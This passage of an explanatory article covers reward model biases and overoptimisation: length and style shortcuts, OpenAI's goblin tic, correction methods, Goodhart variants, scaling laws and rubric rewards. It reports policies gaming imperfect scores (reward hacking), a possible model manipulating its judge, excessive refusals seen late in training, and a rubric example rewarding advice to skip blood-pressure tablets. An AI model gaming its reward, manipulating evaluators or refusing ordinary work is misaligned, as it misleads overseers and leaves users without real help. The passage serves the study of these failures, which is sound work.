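Reward models may also favour a familiar style, since many of their training examples come from a few families of language models. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with particular language models, some positive and some negative. When squared, these figures correspond to roughly 1 per cent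 of the variation in the rankings on average, and 4 to 16 per cent in the stronger cases. Because the test did not control for content, some of the correlation could reflect real differences in quality. If it reflects style, a policy that already writes in the favoured style will score higher without writing better answers.

### Reward models for images

Companies that build image generators also use reward models, usually to estimate how attractive an image is or how well it matches the request. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined which images these models score higher when a request doesn't state a person's race or gives no reason to show anyone undressed. The researchers kept the image generator fixed and adjusted the random noise it starts from, step by step, to raise the score.

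Optimizing images for PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices of anonymous users of a web app, made the images more sexual. The share that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The requests were for ordinary scenes, such as a woman holding a mobile phone.

To study race, the researchers began with images of people from particular groups and used neutral prompts, such as a doctor working at a hospital. After they raised the images' scores from the reward model ImageReward, a classifier labelled 80.5 per cent of the images that had started with a Black subject as White. With another reward model, HPS, the figure was 86.1 per cent. For comparison, when they raised a score that favours fine detail and involves no training data, 10.4 per cent changed from Black to White. The classifier must have made some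 errors, but these would have affected the comparison too and are unlikely to explain a difference of at least 70 percentage points.

The reward models also tended to score male faces higher for jobs that American employment statistics show are mostly done by men, and female faces higher for jobs mostly done by women. The models may have learned to recognise typical pictures as good ones, although showing a typical job-holder doesn't make a picture better. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not trace the cause. Editing bias out of the prompts is evidently not enough to prevent this, because the developers of HPS had used a language model to do that in their training data. The study used only one way of raising the scores, so the size of the effects might differ if a developer retrained the generator itself.

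### The goblins

A shortcut can be as narrow as a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to check for them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

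Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Its instructions told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", which is nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

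The instructions alone might have led the model to mention some goblins, but OpenAI suspected that training had contributed. It used its coding assistant, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score the outputs with these words higher. This figure does not show how often or by how much they scored higher within each dataset. Creature metaphors presumably accompanied playfulness often enough to earn some of the reward meant for it.

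OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. Reinforcement learning changes weights that the model uses in every conversation, so a habit learned under one set of instructions can appear under another.

Reusing the model's outputs as training data then reinforced the habit. Developers often train later models to imitate text that an earlier model wrote, a step called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Once the reward had made creatures common in the model's outputs, later models could learn to mention them from those examples, without any reward for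 playfulness.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it was never offered with the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex against mentioning them.

The evidence for the reward's role is fairly good because OpenAI compared outputs for the same task. The evidence for transfer is more circumstantial. OpenAI did not report a training run without the reward, so the argument relies on two rates rising together and on the contents of the fine-tuning data. The case also shows how long a harmless-looking shortcut can last, since no evaluation score fell, no training measure jumped, and a single mention of a goblin in an answer could easily seem charming.

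### Ways to remove a shortcut

The most direct correction for length is a penalty. Lamparth and colleagues use this one:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and λ sets the strength of the length penalty. If λ is 8, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points and an answer of 170 tokens loses 13.6. The penalty is the same whether the extra tokens explain the tenant's rights or repeat his question. Other ways of suppressing length can also remove useful content. In one study, two methods for reducing the influence of length on reward models lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer.

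A developer can instead estimate how much a feature contributes to the score and subtract that amount. If φ is the feature's value for an answer, such as its length, the formula is

corrected score = original score − g × φ

The developer estimates g from a fixed set of answers by finding the weighted sum of length, confidence and other listed features that best matches the scores. Suppose the weight on length is 0.4 points per 100 words. Subtracting the points due to length lowers a 350-word answer from 3 to 1.6 and a 150-word answer from 2.5 to 1.9, so the shorter answer now scores higher. If the developer repeats the estimate on the same answers with the adjusted scores, the weight on length will be exactly zero and the other weights will be unchanged.

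Fein and colleagues make the correction inside the reward model, in the long list of numbers that it computes for each answer before scoring it. They average these lists for padded answers and for concise ones, and take the difference as a direction that represents length. If h is the list for an answer and p is this direction, scaled to have length 1, then

corrected list = h − α × (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far the list extends in the direction of length. Setting α to 1 removes that part completely, and a smaller α removes some of it. The reward model then computes the score from the corrected list as usual.

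The corrections worked reasonably well for length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list of options, which Fein and colleagues call low-complexity biases. In the older model, the correlation between length and score on a broad benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark across the five models was 70.1 per cent before the corrections and at least 69.3 per cent after each of them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 5 points, which is generous because only about 5 points separated the five best models on the leaderboard.

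The researchers place agreement with the user and familiar style in their high-complexity group of biases. When they removed a direction for agreement, the reward models sided less often with users who were wrong, but always got worse in some other way, such as siding less often with users who were right. The internal signal for "the user suggested this" apparently overlaps with signals that help identify a good answer. The division into simple and complex biases describes which ones this method can remove, so it does not explain why the method fails on the others.

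Even for a simple bias, the right amount of correction varies between models. The researchers measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model scored highest and whether the model could identify the correct answer. Removing the whole confidence direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where some of what they removed had been useful.

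Changing the training data can also make the reward model less likely to learn the shortcut. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes CROME, a method that uses a language model to identify what makes an answer to a particular question good. It then creates pairs of answers that differ in one of those respects, such as factual accuracy, to teach the reward model that the difference matters. It also creates pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant respects and labels them as ties. One way to do this is to replace the question with one that neither answer addresses, which makes both answers useless regardless of their length or formatting. Developers can use CROME without knowing in advance which shortcuts exist.

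In the invented dataset, adding 1,000 ties between long and short answers would cut the lead that a length-only model gives longer answers from 0.85 to 0.41 points. The lead would fall to zero only if the reward model used a feature that explained the lawyers' choices better than length does. CROME raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.3 per cent, with gains of up to 12.4 per cent on safety, and improved the policies trained with it. The method depends on the language model correctly listing what makes an answer good.

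### When a correction moves the problem

Correcting the reward for one feature leaves the rewards for the others in place. If a policy can no longer raise its score by writing more, it may do so by doing more of something else the evaluator rewards. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrate it with the length penalty.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. They used three penalty strengths and repeated each training run four times. They tested the trained models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply its own answer. On TriviaQA, they also asked each model to state its confidence.

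| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU scores showed no problem. But with the stronger penalty, the policy got many more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly and became less reliable for predicting which answers were right. Training without a penalty had caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible.

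The researchers' explanation is that hedging lengthens answers and reward models already score it low, so a length penalty discourages it further. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of the 19 added points came from lost accuracy. The penalty may have mainly damaged the policy's answers, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect.

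The experiment is also narrow. It used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training questions, and a larger model might react differently. Across the four runs with the stronger penalty, the 95 per cent interval for the TriviaQA figure is wide, from 29 to 52 per cent, but entirely below the result without a penalty. A single language model graded the trivia answers, and the researchers did not measure whether the policy had started refusing to answer.

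Other evidence suggests that the resulting behaviour is hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Miao and others applied the same kind of penalty to three somewhat larger models and saw excessive refusals late in training, which is close to the opposite of overconfidence. A length penalty might also favour agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that responses endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In their own training runs, however, the policy did not become significantly more likely to give way when a user challenged its answer.

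A retest of two published length corrections used the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. A language model wrote 64 answers to each question, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. One of the corrections fits a curve of score against length across all questions and subtracts it. On a set of general questions, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the answers pooled together. But selecting the best of 64 means comparing answers to the same question, and among those answers the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers. On mathematics questions, the correction reduced the accuracy of the selected answers from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent for one reward model.

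The other correction, the internal one from *One Bias After Another*, improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth. It may well be the better method, but Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so a test by other researchers would be more convincing.

### Why a fixed test cannot settle it

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind, and none reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without creating another. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, counting retest results. Another 12 reported better results from the policy but did not report what happened to other features that might have replaced the corrected bias. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's quality.

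A larger or more varied set of test answers would not have been enough, according to a proof in the same paper. Suppose, adapting the paper's example, that a score adds up length, confidence and accuracy, all measured on the same scale, and that only accuracy matters. A developer removes length from the score and checks the result on a fixed set of answers in which the three features are unrelated. The check shows that the score no longer depends on length and that nothing else has changed.

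The effect on a policy depends on the model from which training starts. Training makes rewarded features more common, and with them whatever else tends to accompany those features in that model's answers. If its longer answers are usually less accurate, rewarding length lowers accuracy, and removing the reward brings the accuracy back. If its longer answers are usually more accurate, removing the reward does harm. With a convenient choice of training strength, removing length from the score changes each other feature by

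change = −(correlation between that feature and length in the starting model's answers)

Four starting models then give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
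| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same in every row, so the test results are too. The developer therefore cannot tell from the test which row applies. Knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help, because that is also the same in every row.

This proves that a fixed test cannot guarantee success, but such a test may still be informative in practice. The proof also assumes that the test answers come from a source other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model, a developer can in principle estimate how training will shift the model's answers, although the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the model rarely wrote before.

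The same paper proves that a developer can distinguish the outcomes with a different comparison, by training one policy on the original score and another on the corrected score, then measuring the quality of both and every irrelevant feature that might have changed. As a practical version, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a correction on at least two starting models, either with a short training run or by picking the best of many answers. They also suggest recording at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

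This is sound advice, but it requires a trustworthy measure of quality. TriviaQA provides one for trivia, but nobody has one for helpfulness. The advice also covers only the features the developer has listed, as the researchers acknowledge. A developer who listed only length, confidence and sycophancy would not have caught the goblins.

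## What happens when a system is trained against the score

Corrections and better data can remove particular shortcuts. But even without shortcuts, the highest-scoring answer is usually worse than its score suggests, because choosing the highest score favours answers that the evaluator happens to overrate.

### Picking the best of a hundred answers

Suppose the company's evaluator makes only random errors, so that

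score = quality + error

Suppose the quality of the model's answers and the errors in their scores are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model writes 100 answers to the tenant's question, and the company sends him the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n sampling, doesn't change the model, so it shows the effect of selection alone.

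The winning answer scores about 3.5 on average, but its expected quality is only about 1.8. It won partly because it was good and partly because the evaluator overrated it, and the two contribute equally because quality and error vary equally. If the company could see quality directly, it would find an answer worth about 2.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for normal distributions with averages of 0 is

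expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

| Answers to choose from | Average winning score | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

As the company chooses from more answers, quality rises, but so does the gap between score and quality. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error can never make quality fall as the score rises, so a fall must have another cause.

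A developer can allow for random error by discounting the scores. This can change which answer wins only if some scores are noisier than others. An answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 2, so the developer should send the second answer.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

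Manheim and Garrabrant call the loss in this example regressional, one of their four variants of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat, because of the discount just described.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system outside the range where score and quality are correlated. Suppose the answers in the company's data are between 100 and 300 words long, and the longer ones are better. A reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy may then write 2,000 words. This failure is harder to anticipate than random error because the original data contains no answers near that length.

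The causal variant occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, as with length in the housing lawyers' comparisons. A policy that pads its answers can show both variants at once.

In the adversarial variant, an agent deliberately games the measure. A language model in training could be that agent if it learned to write text that manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

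### When errors can be enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors are normally distributed. Suppose instead that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. The largest error is then typically around 10 among 100 answers and around 100 among 10,000. The best quality among 10,000 answers is only about 4, so the answer with the highest score is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its quality is barely above average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, quality falls as the score rises among the top-scoring answers.

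Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that they can also defeat a common safeguard. Developers often limit how far training moves a policy by subtracting a penalty for its KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of

log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

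The KL divergence between the trained policy and the original model is 0 if training has changed nothing. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. The policy is trained to maximise its expected score minus a weight times the KL divergence.

With the 1/x² errors, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that wrote such answers 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. Errors above 100,000 occur in one answer in ten billion. Writing those once in 10,000 answers would also add at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.001. In both cases, at least 99 per cent of the answers are unchanged, so average quality stays almost the same. The policy can therefore raise its score without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

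By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, the best policy reaches any level of quality as the developer weakens the KL penalty, provided that quality has no upper limit.

To find out which case is realistic, the researchers examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random text, and the scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to ordinary answers from a language model. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, although one was ambiguous. They also searched for the text that Starling would score highest. A policy that used the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35, which is more than the divergence from picking the best of 60,000 answers.

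This is reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. The researchers also doubt that error and quality are independent in practice. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, for instance, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in authoritative answers, which also contained more errors. A score with a fixed maximum, such as a mark out of ten, rules out unlimited errors, though a policy can still exploit smaller ones.

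### What the score leaves out

Quality can also fall without any random error, if the score covers only some of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another, and the system's score counts only some of the attributes.

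One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Limited attention and space mean that the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the site starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the other two, and that no attribute can fall below 0:

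| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The total improves at first because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. After the third row, each further gain in the score does more harm than good, and the site ends up worse than it was at the start.

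The first theorem in the paper is that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured one, and get a better score. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and the resource limit must prevent ever larger gains in one attribute from making up for ever larger losses in another.

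These results apply only when the attributes compete, as basic skills and writing did for the teacher with ten hours a week, and not when they reinforce each other, as clarity and accuracy may. They also assume that the score never changes and that the system maximises it fully, whereas a developer can stop at the third row or revise the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, at least in theory, the person can gain by changing the score at regular intervals. The theorems are therefore a reason not to let a system maximise an incomplete score indefinitely, but they don't rule out using one.

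### Rewarding only supported statements

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *From Refuse to Richness*, an experiment on long answers. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, to avoid unsupported claims. The strictest reward was 1 if a judge found no unsupported or contradicted statement in the answer, and 0 otherwise. Leaving out information did not lower this reward.

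Such a reward favours short answers. If each statement has a 5 per cent chance of being unsupported, an answer with 20 statements gets the reward 36 per cent of the time, and one with five statements gets it 77 per cent of the time. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The researchers then added a penalty for answers too short to judge, so the final results come from training with that penalty.

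They compared the strict reward with one for covering the key points of each question, and with a combination that weighted support at 0.5, coverage at 0.4 and a judge's overall preference at 0.1. They also tested the models on checklist tasks and creative writing, which were unlike the training questions.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Key points covered | Statements per answer | Checklist tasks | Creative writing wins |
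|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen, support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek, before training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek, support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
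| DeepSeek, coverage only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek, combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |

Training on each reward improved the qualities that reward measured but worsened those it left out. The support reward also reduced success at creative writing, where unsupported statements are hardly a fault, by roughly half for Qwen and about two-thirds for DeepSeek. The models seem to have learned to write less in general. Only the combined reward improved both models on support and on both kinds of unfamiliar task.

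Language models graded every column, so some of the differences may reflect the graders' biases. Both policies were also small, and the effect might be weaker in larger ones. Still, the same pattern appeared in two model families with no adjustment to the rewards.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A developer might look for a score that is incomplete but safe, in the sense that raising it never lowers quality. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a score unhackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out the formal condition. A score is hackable if there are two policies, P and P′, such that

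expected score of P > expected score of P′, and expected quality of P < expected quality of P′

Policies usually involve chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. This makes the condition very hard to avoid. Suppose three answers have these values:

| | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 1 | 2 |
| Answer C | 3 | 3 |

The score ranks all three answers correctly. But a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 on both score and quality, while a policy that always gives B has a score of 2 and a quality of 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the score and lowers quality.

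Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can follow any policy, including those that involve chance, every score can be hacked unless it is the same for every policy or, as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the result, equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. A score that is the same for every policy cannot guide training.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that training will do harm, because some bad switch exists but training may never make it. In the example, a policy that maximises the score always gives C, which is also the best answer. The theorem also doesn't show how much quality a bad switch would lose. *Correlated Proxies* calls the definition clearly too restrictive, and argues that a better one should distinguish reasonable stand-ins from unrelated ones and state how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking.

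A developer is better off with fewer policies to compare. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable scores always exist for a finite set of policies, or for policies that involve no randomness. A developer choosing between last month's model and this month's only needs a score that ranks those two correctly.

### How the reference score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured how large the loss is in practice. Having people judge the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its scores served as the reference score, the best available estimate of quality. The researchers used 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the reference score changed.

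The reference score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the reference score well:

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

Here a describes the initial gain and b describes how quickly it erodes. Both have different values for the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

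The formulas show where the peak lies. For best-of-n sampling it is at d = a/(2b), and for reinforcement learning at d = e^(a/b − 1). Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1 for both methods, and that b is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling and 0.5 for reinforcement learning:

| d | KL divergence | Reference score, best-of-n | Reference score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
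| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.23 |

Best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Reinforcement learning peaks at about d = 2.7 and loses the whole gain by d = 7.4. Halving b for best-of-n sampling would double the peak score and move the peak to d = 4, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

Gao and colleagues found that b fell steadily as the reward model got larger. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. The researchers attribute the fall in the reference score mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

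Newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to judge quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

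### Newer evidence from creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that compare two short stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to predict readers' votes on pairs of Reddit stories. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs and served as the reference. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts and used them to train policies, the models that write the stories. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the small judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one.

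The divergence that Gao and colleagues observed appeared again. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the policy's rating by its training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the reference fell from 803 to 501. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, which follow the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. The later policy should beat the earlier one about 72 per cent of the time by the training judge's ratings, but about 15 per cent of the time by the reference's.

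A judge's accuracy on existing stories was a poor guide to how well it trained a policy. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the reference more often than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so these comparisons do not show that reasoning caused the difference. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

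These comparisons depend on the reference, a learned model with its own faults. Its agreement with Reddit votes on human stories doesn't show that it judges a trained policy's stories well. It also belongs to the same model family as the smaller judges and gives only verdicts, so it may favour the same stories as the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different language model to compare the best stories from two of the eight settings, it chose those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is practically a tie. In one of these settings, 94 per cent of the highly rated stories from verdict-only training began with the same line. Anyone who read several of them would surely count that as a fault, but a judge that compares two stories at a time may not detect it.

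Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Their curves measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one, and leave out any difference between the large model and what people want. Real quality could start to decline before the large model's score falls.

### Where the peak lies

Imperfect scores can still be useful for training. In every example with a peak, quality rises before it falls, and the rise can last a long time. The six best policies in Raychev and colleagues' main comparison all reached their highest reference rating at step 420 or later, in runs of about 460 steps. A developer who refused to train on an imperfect judge, or stopped after 100 steps, would have missed most of the improvement. In practice, developers have to work out how much they can train against a given score before quality starts to fall.

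Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to the amount of data. In their model, qualities follow a normal distribution, and a developer learns about them only from comparisons. They prove that the gain in average quality is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. K limits the gain when the policy has hardly moved, and the comparisons limit it once the policy has moved further than they can guide it. Beyond that point, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm.

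With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, the limits meet at a KL divergence of 7.6. Increasing the number of comparisons to 100,000 moves that point to 9.9 and raises the largest possible gain by only about 14 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak reference score grew about as slowly as the formula predicts, although a slightly different formula fitted some of the results almost equally well. The team chose among existing answers and did not train a policy, so reinforcement learning may behave differently.

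The evidence is mixed on how a policy's size affects when it peaks. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues found that when the judge wrote out its reasoning, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and one with 4 billion around step 320. These results may be compatible, because a larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. They suggest that a developer who moves to a larger policy shouldn't assume the old number of steps is still safe.

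### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, but the developer cannot tell when to stop from the training score, because it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. The developer needs regular checks from a source not used in training, such as housing lawyers who read a fresh sample of answers every 50 training steps.

A KL penalty slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, but it may do little more than early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that policies with and without the penalty had about the same reference score at the same KL divergence, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings. A penalty can also be too strong. When Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly training held the policy to its starting point, the peak reference rating was 357 with the strongest setting and 1,122 with the weakest, though the weakest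 might not be the best over a longer run.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. If they do this k times at equal intervals, Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. In the earlier illustration, four rounds would add 2.1 points to the reference score of 1.35 at d = 3. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first was at the start, which the researchers did not test.

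Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and average their scores or use the lowest. In the example with 100 answers, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the expected quality of the winner from 1.8 to 2.2. If all four make the same errors, it stays at 1.8. Reward models trained on the same data are likely to share shortcuts such as length, so averaging them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Eisenstein and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

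In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the system picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the starting model's answers instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. If it picks from the top 10 per cent, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as it was before. The evaluator described earlier overrates the one answer in a thousand that opens by praising the question. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers selects such an answer about 63 per cent of the time, compared with at most 1 per cent when picking from the top 10 per cent.

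This protection lowers quality somewhat. With normal errors, an answer from the top 10 per cent has an expected quality of about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for the best of 100. The protection also depends on the starting model, since a fault that already appears in one answer in ten could appear in all the chosen answers. Choosing from a smaller fraction raises scores but weakens the protection. With heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues' results imply that as the fraction shrinks towards zero, the chosen answers become no better than average.

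## Written criteria graded by a language model

Early stopping, ensembles and quantilisation limit the damage from a flawed score. Developers can also try to build a better score with a rubric. Rubrics are now a common way to train models on questions that have no answer key.

### From criteria to a reward

The developer, or a language model working for the developer, writes a rubric for each prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

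reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

A criterion can also describe a fault and have a negative weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an answer credit for each fault it avoids:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / weight of all the criteria

The minus signs drop out of this calculation, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

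Take the patient who asks whether she can use ibuprofen for her back while she is on blood-pressure tablets. A developer might score two answers like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 3 | Met | Met |
| Says that it can harm the kidneys alongside some tablets | 3 | Met | Met |
| Asks which tablets she takes | 2 | Met | Not met |
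| Suggests paracetamol instead | 2 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor at once | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends more than the dose on the packet | −2 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Reward | | 14/15 = 0.93 | 11/15 = 0.73 |

Answer A also tells her that if she prefers ibuprofen, she can take it and skip her blood-pressure tablets on those days. This advice is dangerous, but no criterion mentions it, so training makes answers like A more likely.

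Suppose the developer notices this and adds a criterion with a weight of −3 for advice to skip prescribed medicine. Both answers then score 14/18. The dangerous answer scores lower only if the penalty is greater than 3, which would make it larger than any other weight in the rubric.

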